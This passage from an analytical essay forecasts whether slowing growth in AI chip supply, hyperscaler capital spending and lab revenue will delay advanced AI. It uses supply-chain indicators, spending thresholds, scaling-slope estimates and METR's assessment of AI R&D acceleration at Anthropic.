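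Those rates are for power, so they aren't comparable with Todd's 1.5x. If compute per watt keeps improving 1.4x a year, 2.2x growth in power means about 3.1x growth in compute, and 1.25x means about 1.75x. Growth in compute would slow sharply but end slightly above Todd's rate.

These three forecasts share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Todd cites Patel and the AI Futures Project for his 20%. Europe 2031 starts from the Project's numbers and checks them against an upper bound based on Patel's count of 700 machines. If Patel has underestimated ASML's output, all three forecasts will probably be too low.

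### How long the leading laboratories can outgrow the industry

A slowdown in chip supply wouldn't necessarily affect the leading laboratories immediately, since they can rent a larger share of the total. Josh You estimated in a May 2026 analysis for Epoch AI that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Including xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta, the share was probably just under half.

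He converted OpenAI's published power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's total is less certain, but he thinks it was probably over a million. He also had to guess how many of the 20 million chips sold were already running. About 16 million were if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The share a company uses also differs from the share it owns. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of AI compute in late 2025, but they rent much of it to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

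You illustrates the limit with two companies that start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ.

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the industry.

If chip supply grows more slowly, the labs have to increase their share of total compute faster to keep growing at the same rate, so they reach the limit sooner. Suppose total compute follows the path in the table above and the two companies start with 17.5%. If they quadruple their compute every year, they reach about 65% at the end of 2028 and can't quadruple again in 2029. If they triple it every year, they have about 27% at the end of 2028 and 76% at the end of 2030, so they could keep tripling for two years after chip sales slow, but not for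 a third.

In practice, the leading laboratories would run short of chips before their share reached 100%. Google and Meta need much of their own compute for recommendation systems and other products, and cloud companies have committed much of theirs to long contracts. The laboratories can pay for some of this compute, as Anthropic did when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1. But that gets expensive, and the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% in 2026 by the time of You's analysis.

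Even so, You doesn't expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029. The world's compute would keep growing for years even if spending on chips stayed flat, because buyers would add new and better chips to the ones they already had. In the table above, flat sales from 2029 would still increase the total 1.6x in that year. Researchers can also keep training new models on a fixed amount of compute. But the laboratories could no longer quadruple their compute every year unless the industry more than doubled its yearly spending.

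For premise 3, a forecaster should therefore measure the lag in capabilities from when growth in the leading labs' compute slows, which might not happen until 2031, rather than from when growth in chip supply slows.

### What to watch, and how far ahead

Supply-chain signals give earlier warning than training runs do. The lead times below are rough estimates of how long each signal precedes the training runs it affects.

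| Indicator | Lead over training runs | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's capacity targets | 3–4 years | Up 30% in 2027, possibly another 30% in 2028 |
| TSMC's factory plans | 2–4 years | About 20 factories under construction or being equipped |
| ASML's EUV deliveries | 1–2 years | 17 machines in the third quarter |
| ASML's sales to memory makers | 1–2 years | Up about 75% in 2026 |
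| AI chip sales | 6–12 months | Growing about 2.5x a year |

TSMC's plans suggest that supply will keep growing quickly until at least 2028. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*, the company used to have only four or five factory buildings under construction at once. TSMC expects output from its newest production process, 2 nm, to more than double in 2027, NOWnews reports. It will also open new factories in 2027 and 2028 for the older 3 nm process, which Rubin uses. These plans don't cover the years after 2028, when ASML's capacity matters more.

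ASML delivered 17 machines in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 68, which is close to Patel's figure of about 70. Tom's Hardware reports that customers already want to reserve machines for 2030, so for now deliveries measure supply rather than demand.

| Measure | Low | Undecided | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute sold in 2028, relative to 2026 | Below 3-fold | 3- to 5-fold | Above 5-fold |
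| EUV machines delivered in 2028 | Below 90 | 90–110 | Above 110 |
| AI compute sold in 2030, relative to 2028 | Below 3-fold | 3- to 5-fold | Above 5-fold |
| EUV machines delivered in 2030 | Below 120 | 120–180 | Above 180 |

Over two years, sales would rise just over sixfold if they grew 2.5x a year, and 2.25-fold if they grew 1.5x a year. The gradual taper gives about fourfold growth from 2028 to 2030, which is in the middle of the undecided range. A low figure for 2028 would mean supply growth slowed earlier than Todd expects. A high figure for 2030 would be strong evidence against premise 2, because by then AI chips should have taken most of the capacity they could take from phones.

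Counting deliveries of EUV machines would test the 20% estimate earlier. More than 110 deliveries in 2028 would show that ASML could roughly follow its own plan rather than Patel's slower path. More than 180 in 2030 would mean that the stock of machines was growing by about a quarter a year. That would refute Todd's input but not the slowdown, because on its own it would raise his 1.5x only to about 1.6x or 1.7x.

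A forecaster should also record the share of the world's compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use at the end of 2028. If the share is still below 30%, a slowdown in chip supply might not affect their training runs until 2031. If it is above 60%, the slowdown should affect them within about a year.

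## Judging whether capital spending is flattening

Capital spending pays for chips and data centres, and the companies that spend the most report it every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

If the four companies spend about $730 billion in 2026 and keep raising that by 70% a year, they would spend $6 trillion in 2030, about 5% of the world economy. The growth rate is therefore almost certain to fall, and premise 2 depends on when, how far and why it falls.

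### The yearly series and the guidance for 2027

The yearly figures below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. The 2026 figure must be partly an estimate, and the later ones are analysts' average forecasts.

| Year | Capital spending | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
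| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | +42% |
| 2028 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | +9% |
| 2029 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | −8% |
| 2030 (forecast) | $1.2 trillion | +9% |

Vanguard's total for 2026 is higher than the guidance of the four companies above, so it presumably includes Oracle or others. In January 2026 the four planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, according to Fitzgerald. By July they had raised this to $720–745 billion, and in October they narrowed it to $720–740 billion.

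The companies have so far given no dollar figures for 2027, though Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". They should give figures with their fourth-quarter results in early 2027, if they keep to last year's timetable. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of $1.163 trillion for the hyperscalers.

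A forecaster should compare each year's fourth quarter with the previous year's, since yearly totals can hide a slowdown for most of a year. To meet their guidance for 2026, the four companies need to spend about $215 billion in the fourth quarter. If they spent the same amount in every quarter of 2027, the year's total would be $860 billion, or 18% above 2026, even though spending had stopped growing at the end of 2026. A 2027 total of $1 trillion would also be a marked slowdown. It would be 37% above 2026, but spending in the fourth quarter of 2027 would be only about 27% above the same quarter of 2026. Keeping quarterly spending on a 70% growth path would take about $1.2 trillion in 2027.

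The flat forecasts for 2028–2030 give premise 2 little support because analysts don't have a good record. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Forecasts made a few months ahead are much more accurate. In February 2026, Epoch predicted first-quarter spending of $155.1 billion, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

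### What a given change in spending does to compute

Slower growth in spending is different from a fall in spending, and even a fall doesn't stop compute from growing. The yearly growth in new compute is roughly

growth in new compute = growth in AI spending × improvement in compute per dollar.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The table applies that rate to the earlier chip totals, in which buyers acquire 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and have 53 million at the end of the year. Spending starts at $730 billion and changes at the stated rate in both 2027 and 2028.

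| Change in spending each year | Spending in 2028 | Growth in new compute | Growth in total compute in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +70% | $2.1 trillion | 2.2x a year | 2.3x |
| +30% | $1.2 trillion | 1.7x a year | 1.9x |
| 0% | $730 billion | 1.3x a year | 1.6x |
| −30% | $360 billion | 0.9x a year | 1.3x |

Flat spending from 2027 would slow growth in total compute to about Todd's 1.5x by 2029, so Premise 2 could hold without anyone cutting spending. The 30% gain in compute per dollar may be too low, though. New installed compute grew 2.7x in 2025 on about 70% more spending, which implies a gain of 1.6x per dollar. Part of that gain may come from companies moving money from other equipment to AI.

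In 2023, total spending fell 3% but sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold from a small base, which shows how much shifting spending toward AI can matter. Another shift can't have as large an effect. In late 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put AI at roughly 75% of the spending forecast for five large companies. If that share rose to 100% while the total stayed flat, AI spending would get a one-time increase of a third.

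Company reports break down capital spending only roughly. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, by Fitzgerald's figures, and much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and deliveries. Alphabet splits its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networks (65%) and data centres (35%). Alphabet's split could give early warning of a slowdown, because companies need buildings before they can install servers. If spending on buildings dropped while spending on servers kept rising, companies would probably add compute more slowly a year or two later.

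The four companies' capital spending also leaves out a growing part of the build-out. Meta will pay for only a fifth of $41 billion of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, then lease them from 2028 and 2029. SpaceX plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report. If the four companies' spending stayed flat in 2027, the total including SpaceX would still grow by 23%.

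Conversely, higher prices can raise spending without any increase in compute. In May 2026, *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* reported that the three companies supplying most computer memory had gained unprecedented power over prices. A forecaster should therefore always read spending figures alongside chip sales.

### Waiting for returns

Spending could slow even if investors had plenty of money. Epoch AI's lead-time model, published in September 2025, assumes that investors pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and see what it earns before paying for the next, rather than funding a thousandfold expansion all at once. Each larger step also has a longer lead time.

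| Main constraint | Laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

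Epoch moved its projection of when OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Epoch thought OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year.

Delays accumulate from one round of investment to the next, so the total reaches five years even though $1 trillion is less than two tenfold steps above $15 billion and each step adds only about a year. One way to reproduce Epoch's result is to treat each 2.2x increase as one round. The first round takes a year, and each later round takes about four months longer than the one before, since 2.2x is about a third of a tenfold step. Reaching $1 trillion takes a little over five rounds, or about ten years. Annual growth drops to roughly 2x in the first year, 1.7x in the second and 1.5x by the fifth.

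Epoch is confident about the direction of this effect but not its size. Its main estimate is that a tenfold increase adds a year, but it suggests the increase might add only four months, rather than eight. With four months, the reconstruction above gives a delay of less than two years. Builders can also shorten lead times, as xAI did when it finished Colossus in 122 days, or apply for permits before they have the money. Investors might not have to wait for sales if tests of AI models became good at predicting what the models would earn.

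So far, spending has grown faster than on either of Epoch's paths. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, according to press reports, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. That is about 3x growth, against 2.2x on Epoch's trend and about 2x with the delays. This is partly because OpenAI can still rent more of the world's existing compute, so it doesn't have to wait for every new factory. Returns also arrived sooner than assumed in the model, because existing products began earning far more. The model could still be right about 2028 and later, when the leading laboratories can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute.

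### Cash, debt and the laboratories' bills

Until 2026, the cloud companies could pay for nearly all their capital spending with cash from their own operations. Epoch AI found that, for five of them, cash from operations grew 23% a year from mid-2023 to early 2026, while cash spent on property and equipment grew 70% a year. If those rates held, the spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

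It did so on schedule. In that quarter, Finance.ua reports, spending exceeded operating cash flow by $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, so the four together were about $26 billion short. Epoch's trends had spending passing operating cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet and later that year at Meta, so both were early. A single quarter can be misleading, since Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year and Alphabet had just paid a European fine. Over the first nine months of 2026, the four earned $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

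This doesn't mean the companies are losing money. They spread the cost of a server over about six years in their accounts, so they can report a profit while paying out more cash than they take in. The Decoder notes that all but Oracle also hold large cash reserves. But more of the money now has to come from outside. Suppose spending and operating cash flow both total $700 billion in 2026:

| | Shortfall in 2027 | Shortfall in 2028 |
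|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 70% a year, cash flow 23% | $330 billion | $960 billion |
| Spending grows 30% a year, cash flow 23% | $50 billion | $120 billion |

LaC News24 reports that five large cloud companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, which is a yearly rate of about $290 billion. Alphabet also planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Alphabet and Meta stopped share buybacks, which had cost them over $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Raising $330 billion in 2027 therefore looks possible, but raising $960 billion the next year would be much harder unless AI greatly increased the companies' earnings.

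Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders won't be the immediate limit. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion plan for compute. Investors have since committed nearly that much debt. About $34.5 billion pays for over a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Lenders release the chip money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, instead of waiting for Anthropic to show a return as they would in the lead-time model.

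Most of these lenders have protection, however. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, will cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google partly guarantees the rent on the data centres. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%. The deal is therefore better evidence of lenders' trust in Broadcom and Google than of their trust in Anthropic. Broadcom and two investment firms want to finance over 20 gigawatts in this way by 2028. At the first deal's price, the chips alone would cost about $700 billion, and the suppliers might not be willing or able to guarantee that much.

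The Information describes the opposite view, that capital is already the main bottleneck. Its evidence includes a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies that are much smaller than Google. Both views could be right if a financing shortage affects companies with weaker credit first.

The cloud companies also need their customers to pay. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. None of the figures below comes from audited annual accounts.

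| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI compute, 2025 | $16 billion | Press reports; unaudited |
| OpenAI compute, 2026 | $50 billion | Brockman's testimony; a plan |
| Anthropic compute, 2025 | $6.8 billion | Press reports of company projections; unaudited |
| Anthropic compute, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Epoch AI; unaudited |
| Revenue of both, August 2026 | $105 billion a year | Latest sales extrapolated to a year; unaudited |

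The two laboratories together now spend roughly $90 billion a year on compute, which their revenue just about covers, before salaries and other costs. If their spending kept growing at the same rates, it would reach about $1.1 trillion a year in late 2028. That is nearly as much as analysts expect all the hyperscalers to invest that year, and only an enormous rise in revenue could support it.

### Could revenue reach $10 trillion by 2030?

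Todd of 80,000 Hours extrapolates from frontier AI revenue, which was about $100 billion a year in October 2026 and has grown more than threefold a year for over four years. Four more years of that growth would bring it to $10 trillion around 2030, and he thinks systems that earn that much would probably be close to AGI. The $10 trillion threshold is an order-of-magnitude guess. It is just under 10% of the world economy, less than the roughly 25% that white-collar workers earn, because he assumes that companies would still be adopting AI when revenue first reached that level.

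*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) finds that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The paper also reports signs that growth slowed during 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter but then took about four months to double again. The dates and amounts are too uncertain to be sure. The total also mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share.

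To grow from $100 billion to $10 trillion in four years, revenue would have to multiply by about 3.2 every year, reaching about $420 billion a year by the end of 2027 and $1.3 trillion by the end of 2028. If it were only $500 billion at the end of 2028, it would have to grow about 4.5x in each of the next two years, nearly as fast as in 2025 but from a base many times larger. It would be reasonable to abandon the extrapolation if revenue were below $500 billion at that point, and to consider it still on course if revenue were above $1 trillion.

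Sales to programmers have driven much of the recent growth, but they could not bring revenue to $1.3 trillion on their own. Epoch AI uses a figure of about 30 million software engineers worldwide, so each would have to use about $43,000 worth of AI a year, including those in countries where engineers earn less than that. The 2028 figure is therefore a fair test of whether AI has spread to other kinds of work. It is a weaker test of new capability, because You and Bye expect that even if models stop improving, revenue will keep growing for a while as more people adopt the existing ones.

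### Telling short supply from weak demand

Flat spending could mean that buyers can't get more chips and buildings, no longer want them, or can't raise the money for them. Each of these causes has different signs, but only the first two appear in the usual argument about an AI bubble.

| Sign | Short supply | Weak demand | Lack of finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of renting a chip | Steady or rising | Falls quickly | Steady or rising |
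| Use of existing chips | Customers face waiting lists and usage limits | Chips stand idle | Existing chips stay busy |
| Companies' explanation | Late deliveries | Cancelled orders | Postponed projects |
| Laboratories' revenue | Grows, with prices rising | Stalls | Grows |
| Interest on new debt | Little change | Rises as revenue disappoints | Rises first |

Rental prices are probably the best single sign, provided the forecaster knows how fast they normally fall. If new chips offer 30% more compute per dollar each year, the owner of an old chip has to cut its price by about 23% a year to compete. Even a steady price for the same chip therefore suggests a shortage. If the 30% rise that Epoch AI reported in May 2026 was for the same chips, they rented for about 70% more than they would have after a normal year's decline.

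Other evidence from 2026 points to short supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers repeatedly hit usage limits and outages because its server capacity hadn't kept up with demand. In October, Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion and blamed late deliveries from other companies, in a quarter when revenue from its cloud service grew 48%. The same cut would have suggested weak demand if rental prices had been falling.

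Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tries to measure the shortage directly. It estimates how many tokens a second all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. Epoch calculated how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data, then corrected the result using 111 benchmark runs. The estimates were 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for requests of the length typical for coding agents, and 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens.

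Epoch estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so supply was sufficient in late 2025, except perhaps for the longest requests. The case for a crunch depends on demand growing faster than capacity, at about 10x a year compared with 3.4x. At those rates, demand would exceed the capacity for typical coding requests between spring 2026 and early 2029, depending on where in Epoch's range it started. Even this may overstate the shortage, because the 10x figure counts every token equally, and many come from small models that need far less compute than Kimi K2.6. The rise in rental prices is better evidence of a shortage, because buyers were actually paying more.

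A shortage can also become a glut without much warning. Axios points out that laboratories often have to buy compute before they know what their customers will want. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments in September 2026. If demand weakened in 2028, capital spending might keep rising for a year while companies paid for earlier orders, and rental prices would drop well before spending did. Investors have already reacted. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after they reported their third-quarter results in 2026, according to Finance.ua. Investors' impatience could make future spending harder to finance, but it doesn't show that customers want less AI.

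### Thresholds for 2027 to 2030

The spending thresholds below are roughly midway between the paths for 0%, 30% and 70% growth. They apply to the same four companies throughout, with finance leases included, as in Fitzgerald's figures. A forecaster should also keep a second total that includes SpaceX and any other company that spends over $100 billion a year.

| Measure | Date or period | Low | Undecided | High |
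|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' spending | 2027 | Below $0.9 trillion | $0.9–1.1 trillion | Above $1.1 trillion |
| Fourth-quarter spending | 2028 relative to 2026 | Below 1.3-fold | 1.3- to 2.2-fold | Above 2.2-fold |
| Fourth-quarter spending | 2030 relative to 2028 | Below 1.3-fold | 1.3- to 2.2-fold | Above 2.2-fold |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2027 | Below $200 billion | $200–400 billion | Above $400 billion |
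| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2028 | Below $500 billion | $500 billion–1 trillion | Above $1 trillion |
| Price of renting the same chip | Change over a year | Falls more than 40% | Falls 10–40% | Falls less than 10%, or rises |

If chips improve 30% a year, spending needs to rise only about 15% a year, or 1.3-fold over two years, to produce Todd's 1.5x annual growth in new compute. Slow spending growth in 2028–2030 would therefore fit premise 2, but only if rental prices were still high. If prices were falling and chips were idle, it would instead support the hypothesis that returns to compute fail first.

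High spending from 2028 to 2030 would count against premise 2 if sales of computing power also grew quickly. But if spending more than doubled while those sales grew only 1.5x a year, buyers would mostly be paying higher prices for scarce chips. That would be some of the clearest evidence for a supply limit.

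## Measuring what each tenfold increase in compute buys

Shortages of power, chips or money would delay AGI only if AI capability depends on compute, as premise 3 claims. A forecaster can test that claim by measuring how much capability the best models gain with each tenfold increase in training compute. If the scaling-window argument is right, this gain should stay roughly constant when compute growth slows, so capability should grow more slowly too. If capability keeps growing at the same pace, the gain per tenfold increase will rise sharply, and compute can't have mattered as much as the argument assumes.

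### Why scaling laws do not settle the question

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss (its average error when predicting text) from its size and the amount of text it trains on. These laws have held over many orders of magnitude, but loss is hard to translate into useful work. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law predicts that enlarging a training run from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP lowers the loss only from about 1.85 to 1.80. It doesn't predict whether the better model can take on longer projects, though people often cite scaling laws as proof that more compute will keep producing more capable AI.

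The same increase in compute appears to have a much larger effect on other measures. Estimates by Whitfill and colleagues imply that ten times the training compute makes a model's time horizon about 2.8 times as long, even if algorithms stay the same. Scaling laws like Chinchilla also describe pretraining with a fixed recipe, but most training compute now goes into reinforcement learning, and developers keep changing their recipes.

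### A rough figure for the slope

A direct test has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of capability that the best models have not saturated.
2. Estimate the training compute of the models that set records on it.
3. Estimate how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.
4. Fit a line through capability against the logarithm of compute. Its slope is the gain per tenfold increase.
5. Compare the slope in different periods.

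The ECI suits the first step because Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models saturate the old ones. It has risen 14–15 points a year since 2024, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 4–5x a year, or 0.6–0.7 orders of magnitude. That works out to 20–25 points per tenfold increase in compute, slightly more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

This slope hasn't been constant. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024. A summary of the analysis on the website Tech Jack Solutions gives the rates as 8.2 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it. With compute growing 5x a year throughout, the slope rose from about 12 points per tenfold increase to 22. A forecast for the next two years based on the earlier slope would have badly underestimated progress, even if it had predicted compute correctly.

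The second step is the weakest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that data on training compute are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, so the slope for 2026 combines measured capabilities with an extrapolated compute trend. The slope is about 29 points if the largest runs have grown 3x a year since then, and 14 if they have grown 10x a year.

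The ECI also reduces each model to one number. GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index with 166, but Epoch AI scores it at 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. A forecaster could therefore get different slopes from different subjects, and should decide in advance which scores to use.

### How much of the gain comes from algorithms

The rough figure of 20–25 points includes gains from everything else that improved while compute was growing. Ho and colleagues isolated the effect of compute by comparing models within Meta's LLaMA families. They found an average gain of 0.168 units on their scale for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, which converts to about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase, less than half the rough figure.

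But the gain from each tenfold increase differs between model families. In Epoch's published scores, Llama 2 gained 19 points from a tenfold increase in size, and therefore in compute. Llama 3.1 gained only 12 points from a 50-fold increase, or about 7 per tenfold, and the last step, from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters, added less than 3 points. Returns may be diminishing for the largest models. However, Whitfill and colleagues point out that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter, which may explain some of the flattening.

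The alternative is to estimate algorithmic efficiency first and see what remains for compute. The estimates differ enormously:

- About 3x a year comes from an older study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill and colleagues get a similar 3.5x from time horizons, with a measure that includes post-training.
- The central estimate of Ho and colleagues is 6x. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the models with the highest scores, it rose to 9x.
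- *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 16x to 60x for 2023–2025.

The LessWrong post instead takes 12 score levels on another index and tracks the least training compute any model had needed to reach each one so far. It then fits a line to the decline at each level. The median level gives a 16x drop a year and a weighted average gives nearly 60x, but single levels range from 2x to 30,000x. The post's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

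This is how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with a level someone has already reached. Developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of stronger models and copy proven methods, but a laboratory at the frontier has neither advantage. A commenter also objected that later models may be tuned to the benchmarks. Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they need less training compute for a given score but more compute each time someone uses them. The post is therefore better evidence about how quickly capabilities spread than about how quickly the frontier would advance with no extra compute.

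The table shows what each figure would imply if a gain of 14 ECI points a year were divided between compute growing 5x a year and algorithms improving at the stated rate. The last column shows the yearly gain if training compute grew only 1.5x a year while algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | ECI points per tenfold increase in compute alone | ECI points a year if compute grows 1.5x |
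|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3.5 |
| 3x a year | 12 | 8 |
| 6x a year | 9 | 9 |
| 16x a year | 7 | 10 |
| 60x a year | 6 | 11 |

The faster algorithms improve, the less each tenfold increase in compute contributes and the less a compute slowdown matters. But the choice between 3x and 60x changes the last column by only about three points. It matters far more whether algorithms would keep improving at the old rate once compute slowed. If their progress depended entirely on compute, every row would end up at 3.5.

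### The case for proportional slowing

Whitfill and colleagues build that dependence into their model. It starts from two equations. The first makes a model's time horizon Y a function of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C),

where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. The second describes how algorithms improve:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute available for experiments, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help.

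Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms grow at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to settle down, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, which means that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate g, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g,

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues observed that Y and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If so, γ must have been constant too, and the whole expression reduces to the proportional rule.

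They estimate γ at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ/β. A tenfold increase in both kinds of compute would then make time horizons nearly eight times as long, with roughly half of the gain (in logarithmic terms) coming from better algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model hardly changes the result, since halving the growth of compute would then cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

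To check whether γ is constant, they plotted time horizon against training compute for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and also measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each group of models, and 95% after they adjusted for how far each model departed from the most efficient balance between size and training data. A curve that flattens at higher compute fitted slightly better, explaining 97%. With that curve, a compute slowdown would delay a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two.

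The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, which follows the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. This delays a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability by seven years relative to a straight extrapolation, compared with four years at 50% reliability. The 80% milestone is delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach it come after the slowdown. Suppose, for example, that after five more doublings each one takes twice as long. A milestone seven doublings away then arrives two of the old doubling times late, and one ten doublings away arrives five late.

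Like the 50% projection, the seven-year figure is out of date, because time horizons now double faster than every seven months. If the 80% time horizon doubles every four months from about three hours in September 2026, it would reach a working month in the second half of 2028, about when the slowdown is supposed to start.

Faster growth is also a problem for the rule. With these estimates, a four-month doubling time requires compute to grow about 10x a year. OpenAI's spending on compute roughly tripled in 2026, and each dollar buys perhaps 1.3 to 1.6 times as much compute as it did a year earlier, so its compute probably grew 4–5x. The rule would then predict a doubling time of six or seven months. Raising γ to fit the new data would contradict the derivation, which assumes γ is constant.

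### Can software speed up without more compute?

Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume that labour, whether human or AI, doesn't limit algorithmic progress, which rules out acceleration driven by software alone. Evidence from inside one laboratory began to provide a test of this assumption in late 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

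They estimated that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Under the proportional rule, capability shouldn't accelerate unless compute does.

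This seriously challenges the rule but doesn't yet refute it. The rule also counts compute for experiments, which may have grown faster even if training compute did not. The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and a drop to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

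Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that outsiders can't test. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Only the unreleased models rule out that reading. Once Anthropic releases them or their successors, Epoch can score them independently, which would be a better test than the company's own index. If the acceleration is real and AI caused most of it, as METR suspects, then the exception in premise 4 already applies to some degree.

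### Returns to reinforcement learning

The boost from reinforcement learning may not be repeatable. For illustration, suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% of training compute and total training compute grows 5x a year. To reach half of the total after two years, reinforcement learning compute has to grow about 35x a year. After that, taking over the whole budget would only double its share.

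The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning also gave poor returns. From OpenAI's published charts, he estimated that it needed about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute when answering. On that view, laboratories made fast progress because the first increases took little compute, and further progress would require multiplying the whole training budget.

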